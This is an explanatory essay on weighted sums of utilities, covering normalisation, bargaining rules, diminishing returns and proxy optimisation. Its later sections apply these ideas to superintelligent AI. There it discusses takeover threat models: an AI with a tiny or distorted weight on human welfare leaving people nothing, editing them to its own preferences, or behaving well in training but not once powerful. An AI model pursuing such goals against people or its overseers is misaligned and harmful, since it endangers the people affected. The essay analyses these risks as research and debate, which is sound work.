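|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9090 | 90.90 | 91.00 | 0 |
| 0.9091 | 90.91 | 90.90 | 100 |

Changing the weight by 0.0001 moves A from its worst outcome to its best. Any change that crosses 10/11, however small, has the same effect. The largest attainable W is about 90.9 on both sides of the switching point, so the two ends hardly differ in W there. The experiments on range sensitivity indicate that the weights people report in interviews are far too imprecise to settle such a choice.

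### Armstrong's proposal to normalise and add

The same jump came up in an online discussion of bargaining. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published *Gains from trade*, a post about deals between agents of very unequal power. His example is a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that owns at most one leaf. He argues that under range normalisation a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production would go towards satisfying the slug, and that the republic would never accept this.

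Armstrong therefore proposes a different scale. An agent's utility is 0 at the default point, where there is no deal, and 1 at its "utopia" point, where it also controls all of the other agent's decisions:

û = (u − default) / (utopia − default)

Both agents then maximise the plain sum of the two rescaled utilities. Armstrong calls this the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution. The republic can gain only a leaf from controlling the slug, so its utility is divided by a tiny number and gets a large weight in the sum, whereas the slug could gain a galaxy, so its utility is divided by an enormous number. A 2019 follow-up, *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, interprets the scale as what an agent would pay to move from the default to full control.

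Wei Dai, whose earlier post on merging AI systems also involved linear combinations of utilities, raised two cases in the comments. In one, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice's utility is linear. Bob's rises by 1 over his first unit, then by only a ninth per unit until he has 1.9 units, and then stops. Bob can therefore gain at most 0.1 from a deal, so the normalisation multiplies his utility by ten. Between 1 and 1.9 units, his rescaled utility rises by 10/9 per unit, whereas Alice would gain only 1 per unit, so Bob ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1, although Bob hardly cares about having more than one. Armstrong accepted the calculation but attributed the result to Bob's low utopia point. He noted that a sudden rise in Alice's utility just above her default could turn the deal in her favour.

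Dai's other case has two agents with linear utilities. Suppose Alice has $1,010 and Carol has $1,000, with utility equal to money. Alice could gain at most Carol's $1,000, so a dollar adds 1/1,000 to her rescaled utility. A dollar adds only 1/1,010 to Carol's, so the sum is highest when Alice takes all $2,010. If Carol had $1,020 instead, she would take everything. Because the frontier is straight, the small difference in wealth determines which agent gets all the money.

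Another commenter pointed out that this gives Alice a reason to turn down free money. Suppose that before the deal someone offers her $500 on condition that Carol gets $520. Accepting would make both richer, but Carol would then have $1,520, more than Alice's $1,510, and would take the whole amount. The commenter thought the default point should ideally be fixed before any such offer.

Armstrong agreed that Dai had understood the proposal correctly, and replied that any method that maximises a sum will almost always pick one end of a straight segment. Dai took this as a reason to consider methods such as the Nash product, which still lead to Pareto-optimal outcomes but are much more likely to pick a point in the middle of a segment.

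Armstrong gave several reasons for staying with the sum. One is that a utility function should already include an agent's aversion to risk. An agent then has no reason to prefer the midpoint to an even chance of either end, since both have the same expected utility. He extended this argument to agents who don't yet know whom they will meet. He compared his rule with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both agents the same fraction h of their possible gain and makes h as large as possible. His rule gives them fractions x and y, where x + y is at least 2h because the rule maximises the sum. An agent who is equally likely to be on either side of the deal expects (x + y)/2 under his rule, which is at least h.

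Dai answered with a counterexample. Alice has $1,000 and an even chance of meeting Carol, who has $1,010, or Dave, who has $10. She loses everything to Carol or gains $10 from Dave, an average loss of $495. Armstrong replied that he had assumed maximum ignorance about the other party, and that Alice would no longer prefer the rival rules if Dave had only slightly less than she does. The second claim isn't quite right for linear utilities. If Dave had $990, the average loss would shrink to $5, but it could never become a gain, because Alice loses all her money when she loses and can win only from people who have less than she does.

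Another commenter pointed out that the averaging argument fails because x and y are on different scales. When Alice meets Dave, gaining his $10 counts as 1, because it is all she could gain. When she meets Carol, losing $1,000 counts as −0.99, because she could have gained $1,010. The average is slightly above zero on the rescaled measure, but Alice expects to lose almost half her money. Armstrong replied that an agent with varied goods and wants could meet a situation and its mirror image at the same scale, and that settling the matter would require a probability distribution over possible partners. He conceded that his proof rested on "premises of uncertain validity".

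Under the proposal, no agent can lose more, on its own scale, than it could have gained. The republic can therefore lose at most a leaf. Alice gets no protection when facing Carol, because she could have gained $1,010 and has only $1,000 to lose. Armstrong also offered a version that allows only deals that leave both agents better off than the default. He expected it to do worse on average, because an agent would give up its chances of winning at someone else's expense.

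He denied that the richer agent always wins. When a commenter gave Alice $1,000 and Bob $1,100, Armstrong constructed utilities with these values, joined by straight lines:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has all $2,100 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob has all $2,100 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Alice, who starts with less, takes everything. This answers the complaint about power, but one of the two still ends with nothing.

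Armstrong's remaining reply was that the straight segments of a frontier are likely to be short with complex real-world values and with anything that has diminishing marginal utility, so nobody loses much by landing on one end of a segment instead of the other. A critic doubted that this covers most dealings between people, because utilities are roughly linear when the stakes are small, and people value goods in similar proportions when the goods are interchangeable. Armstrong admitted that the rule has a problem with nearly linear preferences if both sides value things alike, but he expected such cases to be rare.

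## When the sum itself protects a component

In the 100-unit example, A gets nothing at a weight of 0.9. If B's returns halve after 60 units, A gets 40 units at the same weight. So a weighted sum sometimes gives a component a large share, and one can work out when it must.

### Raising a weight never hurts

If the chooser raises A's weight and leaves everything else alone, A never does worse at the maximum. To prove this, write R for the weighted sum of all the other components, so that the total is R + a·u_A when A's weight is a. (The weights needn't sum to 1 here.) Suppose the chooser picks option x when A's weight is a, and option y when it is some larger number b. Since x is best at weight a and y is best at weight b,

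R(x) + a·u_A(x) ≥ R(y) + a·u_A(y)

R(y) + b·u_A(y) ≥ R(x) + b·u_A(x)

Adding the two inequalities cancels R, and rearranging gives

(b − a)·(u_A(y) − u_A(x)) ≥ 0

Because b is larger than a, u_A(y) is at least as large as u_A(x).

In *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024) prove the same thing for costs: raising a term's multiplier never increases that term. Their proof assumes nothing about the option set, so it holds for frontiers with dents and for indivisible options. They also cover cases where no option attains the lowest total, by comparing options that come arbitrarily close to it.

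When B's returns halve after 60 units, A's value at the maximum rises in steps, from 0 to 40 at a weight of 0.833 and from 40 to 100 at 0.909. There can be infinitely many steps, as in an example from Fornasier and colleagues, restated here in terms of benefits. The first unit for one component reduces the rest by 1/2, the second by 3/4, the third by 7/8, and so on. A multiplier of 0.8 on that component gives it two units at the maximum, and 0.9 gives it three. At a multiplier of 1 there is no maximum, because every further unit adds slightly more to the sum than it takes away.

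This regularity helps in finding the weights at which an outcome changes. Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2023), in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives*, describe a 1979 method for two objectives. It starts with the best option for each objective alone, draws a straight line between them, and takes the next weights from the line's slope. In the stepped example, the line from (100, 0) to (0, 800) has a slope of −8, which corresponds to a weight of 8/9 on A. Maximising the sum at that weight gives (40, 600), where W is 102 instead of 89. The method then repeats the step between neighbouring options. Here it finds only ties between those neighbours, at weights of 5/6 and 10/11 on A. Since A's value can't fall as its weight rises, A's value must be 40 everywhere between those two weights.

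The theorem does not guarantee a component any particular value. In the original example, A's value is 0 at every weight below 10/11, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also requires the other weights to keep their proportions. Suppose there are three components and two options, with utilities (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1.2, 0). At weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first option wins by 0.40 to 0.36. At weights of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the second wins by 0.54 to 0.50. The first component's value drops from 1 to 0 even though its weight rises, because its weight grows by only a quarter while the second component's grows by half.

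### What a majority of the weight secures

Guaranteeing A a minimum requires a limit on how much the other components can add to the sum, and there is no such limit without a rule for setting the units. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* illustrates this with someone who is far more confident in average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average welfare, than in total utilitarianism. If she sets the units so that the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice that affects population size, because the actual world has billions. If she makes them agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines almost everything, even if she hardly believes it.

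Range normalisation supplies the missing limit, since each component can then gain at most 1. Let A have weight w, and let v be its normalised value at the maximum. Some option gives A its best value, 1. There the sum is at least w, even if every other component is at 0. At the option the chooser actually picks, the others contribute at most 1 − w, which is what they would contribute if all of them were at their best. The chosen option has the larger sum, or at least an equal one, so

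w·v + (1 − w) ≥ w

v ≥ 2 − 1/w

| Weight on A | Least A can keep of its range |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

No limit higher than 8/9 is possible, as shown by three options with normalised values of (1, 0), (8/9, 1) and (0, 0), where A's value comes first. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first two both have a sum of 0.9, so the chooser may pick the second, which leaves A with exactly 8/9. If the second option gave A slightly more than 8/9, it would have the highest sum. The third option cannot win, but it sets A's worst feasible value at 0. Without it, that value would be 8/9, range normalisation would stretch the gap between 8/9 and 1 to the full scale, and A would get its best value.

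The same arithmetic applies to range voting, in which voters score each candidate between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins. If 60 voters out of 100 have the same preferences and give their favourite a 1, the winner can't be a candidate they score below 1/3. Their favourite has at least 60 points, so the winner needs at least 60 too. The other 40 voters can give a candidate at most 40 points, so at least 20 must come from the majority, which is 1/3 of a point per voter.

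*Statistical normalization methods* also requires that a chooser who is very confident in a theory should not generally do what that theory regards as very bad. Range normalisation over the options at hand satisfies this in every decision, by the limit above, but the equal-variance rule that the article favours doesn't. Suppose there are 10,000 options. Half give A its best value and half its worst, while B gets its worst value from all but one, which is also worst for A. Dividing by the standard deviations gives A a range of 2 and B a range of about 100. At weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, B's one good option adds 10 to the sum and A's best adds 1.8, so the sum is highest for an option that is worst for A. A would need a weight above 0.98 to prevent this. The article requires only that such results not be general, and this case is contrived, but it shows that equal variance doesn't guarantee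 a heavily weighted theory a minimum in each decision.

Broad normalisation, which fixes the units once for all the decisions a chooser might face, also removes the floor. The version in *Statistical normalization methods* gives every component the same expected range over those decisions. In a particular decision, though, A's range might be average while B's is ten times the average. If A has weight 0.9 and B has weight 0.1, B can then add 1.0 to the sum and A only 0.9. A heavily weighted component can therefore lose everything in decisions where other components' ranges are unusually large. It may make up for this in decisions where their ranges are small, but that isn't guaranteed either.

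Even where the floor of 0.89 applies, it may lie below the default point, because it is a fraction of a range that can include terrible outcomes. With the extra option (−900, 0) in the running example, A's range is 1,000 units and the floor is at about −11. A ends at 0. If A would have kept half the resource without an agreement, this leaves it 50 units worse off. A would need a weight of at least 20/21, about 0.952, for the floor to guarantee its default value.

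*Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises the worry that counting the worst outcome invites extortion. Here, someone able to bring A down to −9,900 would lower the floor from −11 to about −1,011, even without carrying out the threat.

### Coalitions of light components

Range normalisation does not guarantee a component any protection if its weight is one half or less. Suppose A has weight 0.4 and six other components have weight 0.1 each. One option gives A its best value and the other six their worst, for a sum of 0.4. Another gives the six their best values and A its worst, for a sum of 0.6. Maximising the sum favours the second option, even though A has four times the weight of any other component.

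The six can outweigh A only because they can be satisfied together. If the chooser could satisfy just one of them at a time, the best alternative to A's favourite would have a sum of 0.1, and A would win easily. Let M be the largest weighted sum that the other components can reach together. Repeating the earlier proof with M in place of 1 − w gives

v ≥ 1 − M/w

If at most one of the six can be satisfied, with the rest at 0, M is 0.1 and A keeps at least 0.75 of its range. This floor falls to 0.5 if two can be satisfied together, 0.25 if three can, and 0 if four can. So a component with less than half the weight can still have a floor, provided that few enough of the others can be satisfied at once.

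The result then depends on whether the six count as six components or as one. Suppose again that only one of them can be satisfied at a time, and that an analyst first averages them into a single component with a weight of 0.6. That average runs from 0 to 1/6, and range normalisation stretches it to run from 0 to 1. Satisfying one of the original six now adds 0.6 to the sum rather than 0.1, and A loses, even though the preferences and the total weights are the same in both calculations. Anyone who uses the majority limit therefore has to decide what counts as a separate component before normalising, because the formula doesn't determine it.

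### Diminishing returns

The other source of protection lies in the utility functions. Suppose a chooser divides a resource and each component gains less from each further unit. If both components receive some of it at the maximum, moving a little from one to the other can't raise the sum in either direction. The last bit spent on A must therefore add as much as the last bit spent on B:

w_A × (A's marginal utility) = w_B × (B's marginal utility)

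where a component's marginal utility is the gain from a small further amount of the resource, per unit.

In the running example both marginal utilities were constant, at 1 and 10, so the two sides were 0.9 and 1.0 and could never meet. Now make each utility the logarithm of what the resource produces:

u_A = log(x)

u_B = log(10·(100 − x)) = log(10) + log(100 − x)

B's productivity of 10 has become a constant, log(10), which is the same for every division and so can't affect the choice. A's marginal utility is 1/x and B's is 1/(100 − x), and the condition becomes

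0.9/x = 0.1/(100 − x)

The solution is x = 90, so A gets 90 per cent of the resource and B gets 10 per cent, equal to their weights. The split would be the same even if B produced a thousand times as much per unit.

The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* solves this problem for any number of components, using network bandwidth as the resource. It introduces a number λ that works like a price per unit. At price λ, a component with weight w takes w/λ units, because any further unit would add less to the sum than it costs. At a price of 0.02, A takes 45 units and B takes 5, which leaves half of the resource unused. At 0.01, they take 90 and 10, which uses all of it. No other amounts give a higher W minus cost at that price. Every division of 100 units costs the same, so no other division can have a higher W. The price is also roughly the value of an extra unit,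 since a 101st unit would raise W by about 0.01.

Prices can also help when resources are lumpy or utilities are irregular. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* extends the method to any option set and calls it "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is correct. It may find none, for instance when demand jumps from 80 units to 120 at some price and is never exactly 100.

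Maximising a weighted sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the amounts, each raised to the power of its weight. If the default is to receive nothing, this is the Nash product for components that are linear in the resource. But logarithmic and linear components represent different preferences, including over gambles, so a chooser who replaces a linear component with its logarithm is no longer maximising the original sum.

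### How much curvature is enough

Logarithms are one point on a scale. Suppose that a unit of resource produces one unit of goods for A and ten for B, as before, and that the marginal utility of goods falls as the amount to the power −g. A g of 0 gives the constant returns of the running example, and a g of 1 gives logarithms. If A gets x units of resource and B gets y, the last bits add equally when

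0.9·x^(−g) = 0.1·10·(10·y)^(−g)

which means that A's goods are 0.9^(1/g) times B's. A's share of the resource is therefore

x/(x + y) = 0.9^(1/g) / (0.9^(1/g) + 0.1)

| g | Fall in marginal utility when the amount of goods doubles | A's share of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.03% |

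Very slight curvature is enough to protect A here. At g = 0.1, doubling what a component has reduces its gain from the next unit by only 7 per cent, yet A still receives more than three quarters of the resource. But the example is favourable to A, because B's productivity of 10 is barely above the threshold of 9. If B's productivity were 100, A's share would be 45 per cent at g = 0.5 and practically nothing at g = 0.1.

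Above g = 1, the weights have less and less effect on how the resource is divided. The more steeply marginal utility falls, the closer the chooser comes to giving A and B equal amounts of goods, which takes ten units of resource for A for every one for B. At g = 10, A receives 91 per cent of the resource with a weight of 0.9 and still 86 per cent with a weight of 0.1. Shares of the resource match the weights at every level of productivity only when utility is logarithmic.

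For every positive g, marginal utility grows without limit as the amount approaches zero. No component can end up with nothing, since its first sliver of resource would be worth more than anything the other could do with it. Many utility functions aren't like that. If the first unit for A has only a finite value, A gets nothing whenever

w_A × (A's marginal utility at zero) ≤ w_B × (B's marginal utility with the whole resource)

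If A's marginal utility starts at 1, as in the running example, A can pass this test only if B has diminishing returns. If B's marginal utility falls steadily from 10 to 9.5 over the 100 units, B's last unit still adds 0.95 to the sum, while A's first would add 0.9, so A gets nothing. If B's marginal utility falls steadily from 10 to 8 instead, it reaches 9 after 50 units, and the chooser gives A the other 50 if A has constant returns. Diminishing returns for A can only reduce what it gets beyond the first unit.

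It can also be reasonable for a heavily weighted component to receive none of the resource. Suppose both components are logarithmic, and A already has 950 units from another source while B has none. The 100 units to be allocated bring the total to 1,050, and A's share in proportion to its weight is 945. A already has more than that, so the chooser gives all 100 units to B.

In the example in Armstrong's 2019 post *When Goodharting is optimal*, the resource is a robot's time. (Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to mislead once someone optimises it.) The robot can collect points for either of two reward functions by standing on different squares, but it doesn't know which function is right. The optimal policy is to stay on one square for ever if returns are constant, but to keep going back to both if a square's returns fall slightly each time the robot uses it.

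One commenter objected that it may be hard to infer exactly how fast marginal utility declines, and that the candidate utility functions with the slowest decline would probably dominate an average over the possibilities. The objection is right about unscaled utilities. Suppose A is logarithmic in its resource, and B is equally likely to be logarithmic or linear, gaining 10 per unit. With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the chooser gives A fewer than two of the 100 units, although A would get 90 if B were certainly logarithmic. The reply under the post was to renormalise the candidates. If the linear one is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the 100 units, A receives about 94, so here too diminishing returns protect A only when the utilities are suitably scaled.

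### Compatible and opposed components

So far A and B have competed for a resource that can serve only one of them at a time. Suppose the chooser in the running example finds a joint project that yields 0.8 for A and 8 for B per unit of resource, which is 80 per cent of what each would gain if the unit were spent on that component alone. Each unit adds 0.72 + 0.80 = 1.52 to the sum, compared with 0.9 from A's own project and 1.0 from B's. The chooser therefore puts everything into the joint project, and A ends with 80 and B with 800. This remains the best choice at any weight on A between 0.714 and 0.976, so small errors in the weight no longer matter much. If the joint project gave each of them only 52 per cent, a unit would add 0.988, and the whole resource would still go to B.

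Joint options protect components under range normalisation as well, including ones with little weight. Suppose some option gives every component at least a fraction c of its range. The sum at that option is at least c, so at the maximum it is too. The others contribute at most 1 − w, which leaves A with

v ≥ 1 − (1 − c)/w

With c = 0.8, the component with weight 0.4 that lost everything to six lighter ones keeps at least half of its range. With c = 0.95, even a component with weight 0.1 keeps at least half. At c = 1, every component gets its best value and the weights don't matter, though Emmerich and Deutz describe such ideal solutions as the exception in practice. This floor depends on how well the worst-off component does under the best compromise, so a chooser can raise it by finding better compromises without changing the weights.

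*When Goodharting is optimal* makes the same point with its robot. If an added square gives a good part of both rewards, the robot goes there and stays, even though it still considers one reward function more likely than the other. The post contrasts this with antagonistic rewards, where the best square for one reward takes points away from the other. Its example of antagonistic goals is keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering.

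In a comment, the author of the post says that diminishing returns soften a conflict over a shared budget but can't resolve one in which raising one reward directly lowers the other. To see why, let A and B both depend on a single quantity x between 0 and 100, with u_A = √x and u_B = −10·√x. A's returns diminish steeply, but B's losses diminish at the same rate, so the sum is

W = 0.9·√x − 0.1·10·√x = −0.1·√x

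and the chooser sets x to 0. With a factor of 8 instead of 10, W would be +0.1·√x and x would be 100. Diminishing returns produced a compromise earlier because B's marginal utility fell as it received more, until it met A's. Here the two stay in the same ratio at every x.

Maximising the sum can produce a compromise between directly opposed components, so the comment goes too far if it denies this. Suppose B's loss is x rather than 10·√x. Raising A still always lowers B, but B now loses more for each unit A gains as x rises. The sum 0.9·√x − 0.1·x is highest at x = 20.25, where A has 4.5 out of a possible 10. Diminishing returns in A fail to produce a compromise when B's losses level off at least as fast as A's gains.

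Opposition can also be worse for a component than neglect. When components compete for money, the loser gets none, but the chooser has no reason to harm it. Suppose instead that u_A can lie anywhere between −100 and 100, that it is 0 if the chooser does nothing, and that u_B is always −10·u_A. At weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the sum is −0.1·u_A, so the chooser tries to bring u_A down to −100. Range normalisation with the same weights reverses the outcome. B's normalised value is then always 1 minus A's, and the sum is 0.1 plus 0.8 times A's value. A therefore reaches 1, which is more than the 0.89 that its weight guarantees, and B falls to 0, as it would even with a weight of 0.49.

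## What changes as the optimiser grows more capable

So far, the running example has had a fixed budget of 100 units and fixed yields of 1 and 10. An optimiser can become more capable by gaining resources or by finding a better way to turn them into one of the components. Extra resources rarely reduce a heavily weighted component, but a better way to produce a different component can reduce it to zero.

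### More resource and better production

Suppose A has a weight of 0.9 and soon has enough. With x units of resource, its utility is

u_A = 1 − e^(−x)

which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. B has a weight of 0.1 and gains b per unit without limit. The chooser spends on A until a little more resource would add as much to the sum through B, which happens when

0.9·e^(−x) = 0.1·b

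x = ln(9/b)

As long as the budget is at least ln(9/b) units, A gets ln(9/b) units and B gets the rest. With b = 1, A gets 2.2 units and reaches 89 per cent of its maximum, whether the budget is ten units or a million. A's share of the resources falls from 22 per cent to about 0.0002 per cent between those two budgets, but A is no worse off.

At the maximum of the sum, A's utility is 1 − b/9, so it falls steadily as production of B improves and b rises.

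| B's gain per unit (b) | Units for A | A's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 9 or more | 0 | 0 |

Once b reaches 9, even the first small amount of resource adds no more to the sum if it goes to A than if it goes to B. A then gets nothing, however large the budget is.

Progress that raises both components' yields by the same factor does not harm A. If each unit of resource yields a units of goods for A and b for B, and u_A = 1 − e^(−a·x), then A's utility at the optimum is 1 − b/(9a), which depends only on the ratio of b to a. When both yields rise from 1 to 10, A still reaches 89 per cent of its maximum and needs only 0.22 units of resource.

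The result also depends on B's utility having no upper limit. Suppose it levels off too, with u_B = 1 − e^(−b·y) for y units of resource and a budget of 3 units. A then gets 2.60 units at b = 1, 2.52 at b = 3, 2.70 at b = 9 and 2.95 at b = 100. Better production at first shifts a little of the budget to B, but as b keeps rising, B gets close to its maximum with less and less, and the rest goes to A.

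More resource does hurt A in one situation, when B has increasing returns. Let u_A = x and u_B = y²/10, with the same weights. With 80 units, the weighted sum is 72 if A gets everything and 64 if B does. With 100 units, the sums are 90 and 100. The optimiser therefore gives A all 80 units in the first case but nothing in the second.

### Weights tuned on a small option set

People usually choose weights with familiar options in mind. Suppose a designer knows of three, with utilities (1, 0), (0.8, 3) and (0, 4), where A's utility is listed first. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give sums of 0.90, 1.02 and 0.40. The compromise has the highest sum, so the weights look well balanced. Later the system discovers a fourth option, (0, 12), with a sum of 1.20. It switches to that option, and A's utility falls from 0.8 to 0 under the same weights.

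In the original option set, B could add at most 0.4 to the sum so, by the same reasoning as for the majority limit, A could not fall below 1 − 0.4/0.9, or about 0.56. That floor falls to zero once B's range reaches 9. Normalising B to its new range would restore a floor, but it would also change how much of B the designer demands in return for a unit of A, and discovering a new option is no reason to change that.

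A wider search can also help A. If the system had also found (0.5, 10), that option would have won with a sum of 1.45. So the effect of a larger option set depends on whether it adds good compromises or only better extremes.

The saturating example shows how misleading a small-scale test can be. With b = 1, the chooser spends the first 2.2 units on A. If its budget is 2 units, it therefore spends everything on A, and an observer might conclude that it cares about nothing else. With the same weights and a budget of a million units, it spends 99.9998 per cent on B.

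### A weight of zero

A component can also be missing from the sum. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about objectives that omit some of what matters. The theorem assumes that every feature of the world uses up a limited resource and that increasing any included feature always raises the objective. Maximising the objective then pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resource to increase an included feature. Neth gives the example of a university department that measures research success by the number of publications and ends up publishing many variations of the same paper.

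This needn't make things worse overall. In one of Neth's examples, the features are happiness x and beauty y, neither can go below 0, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True value is x + y, which is highest when both are about 3.32. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. If it started from (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started from (2, 2), true value rises slightly. In another example, the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and true value is x + 2y. An objective that omits x does no harm there, because true value is itself a weighted sum on a straight frontier, and maximising it also leaves x at its minimum.

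The first example also shows how a small weight differs from a weight of zero. If beauty has weight w and happiness has weight 1 − w, then 2^y = 20w at the maximum, as long as w is at least 0.05. Below that, beauty gets nothing, as if its weight were zero. But if the limit rises from 20 to 20,000, beauty still gets nothing with a weight of zero, while a weight of 0.001 gives it 4.3, more than it got from equal weights under the old limit.

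### Would a tiny weight on human welfare be enough?

Some people draw hope from this kind of arithmetic when they think about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Such a system might have its own goals and care about people only slightly. But people need very little compared with the resources of a galaxy, so slight concern might be enough to give them a good life.

For example, suppose the AI controls a trillion units of resource. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−x) when people get x units, and it has a tiny weight w. The rest of the weight is on another goal, whose utility is the fraction of the trillion units devoted to it. To maximise the weighted sum, the AI gives people about ln(w·10^12) units, provided w is more than about one in a trillion.

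| Weight on human welfare | Units for people | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| One in a billion | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| One in a trillion | 0 | 0 |

If people's utility has a weight of one in a million, people get nearly everything they could want, and the other goal loses about a hundred-billionth of its maximum. The weight needed for this falls as the total grows.

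The result depends on the other goal's utility being measured by its fraction of the total. If that utility instead rises by 1 for every unit, however many the goal already has, the first unit for people is worth more than a unit for the other goal only if human welfare has more than half the weight. With a weight of one in a million, people get nothing. A larger galaxy would not change that, and neither would any ordinary reduction in the resources people need. Those needs would have to fall by a factor of a million just to put that weight on the threshold. For a fixed total, rescaling the weights turns either case into the other, but the two cases give different results as the AI gains resources.

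Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods. They discuss the hope in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't dispute the arithmetic, but they object that having partly human-like values is not the same as having the full set of human values at a low weight. The calculation above assumes that one component is human welfare itself, but an AI might instead have a component that resembles human welfare and lacks something essential.

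They imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty. It would steer towards a future in which the same "best" day repeats for ever. They don't think this is likely, since engineers able to get so close to human values could probably also stop the AI before it acted. The case has the structure of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, with novelty as the omitted feature.

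Even a concern for "free people getting what they want" could mean many things. Soares and Yudkowsky mention an AI that grants any wish within a small budget, so humanity perishes as soon as someone wishes for its destruction. Another AI might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous. Giving such a component more weight would only produce more of the wrong outcome.

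They also argue that components interact. Many people want to preserve nature, but would probably remove the parasites that eat other animals alive if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them in some ways. It could, for example, put a weight of one in a million on preserving people and the same weight on people being the way it prefers.

| Option | Preserving people | People as the AI prefers them | Contribution to the sum, in millionths |
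|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people as they are | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Keep an edited version | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

The AI chooses the edited version, which achieves 90 per cent of what preservation requires by the AI's own standard. The people might consider the result as bad as death. Preservation would need more than ten times the weight of the other preference to prevent this, however many resources the AI has to spare.

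Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that if an AI behaves well 95 per cent of the time during training, one can't infer that it is 95 per cent good and will leave people a respectable share. Good behaviour in a narrow set of situations is weak evidence of how an AI will behave when it can reshape the world. The chooser that spent its first 2 units on A is an example of this with a single weighted sum and no hidden or distorted values.

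### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended a more hopeful view in comments on a 2023 post by Soares. He rejected the confident claim that AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms, though he still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

His main evidence was human behaviour. People care a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thought humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of any existing weak agents. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he found it odd to be so sure that AI would be a million times less kind.

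Christiano added that a mind with many messy, unrelated preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If a mind has a thousand independent preferences and each has a one in a thousand chance of being kind, the probability that at least one is kind is 63 per cent. Training would also do little to remove a concern so small that it hardly affects behaviour. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human evolution that might explain kindness, such as trading favours and using empathy to understand others. Christiano replied that if so many separate things can produce kindness, other minds will probably have some of them too. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their developers train them to be considerate. He accepted that enough training on cases where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually eliminate it.

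This argument from variety also applies to unwelcome preferences. Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of some other human-like trait, such as enjoying power over others or the suffering of enemies. Christiano answered that he was arguing only against indifference, and that an AI might well have preferences about people that conflict with the preferences of those people. That is a fair reply on the question of indifference, but it doesn't settle how people would fare.

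Soares doubted that even humans have the kindness Christiano described. He said that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. On this view, a preference that takes few resources to satisfy can still lose to a slightly different outcome that scores better, as with the edited people above. Christiano thought that ordinary people would notice if the creatures disliked the help and try something else. He also thought that respecting people's autonomy and present wishes would be enough for an AI to avoid killing them, without working out what they would want after ideal reflection.

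The two disagreed mainly about which kinds of concern are common among possible minds, and no calculation with weights can settle that. During the discussion, Soares moved slightly towards the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred. At the time of the 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky still thought the hope of a small good future was most likely an illusion.

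Christiano described an agent's kindness as the share of its resources it would spend on helping, as the weight it gives to that part of its preferences, or as the fraction of its members who are kind if the agent is pictured as a group. These measures can differ enormously. An agent that spends a trillionth of its resources on people has by definition left them something, but one that puts a trillionth of its weight on people may leave them nothing. Christiano allowed for this when he listed other ways an AI might kill people despite caring about them. One was that it might value every extra bit of resources enough that giving up what people need to survive would matter to it.

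### Experiments with concave rewards

Reinforcement learning gives some experimental evidence on whether maximising a weighted sum can sacrifice one of its components. In this kind of training, a system tries actions or answers, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those with higher rewards. If several scores matter, developers commonly add them up with weights. An alternative is to apply a concave function, which has diminishing returns, so a point on a low score counts for more than a point on a high one.

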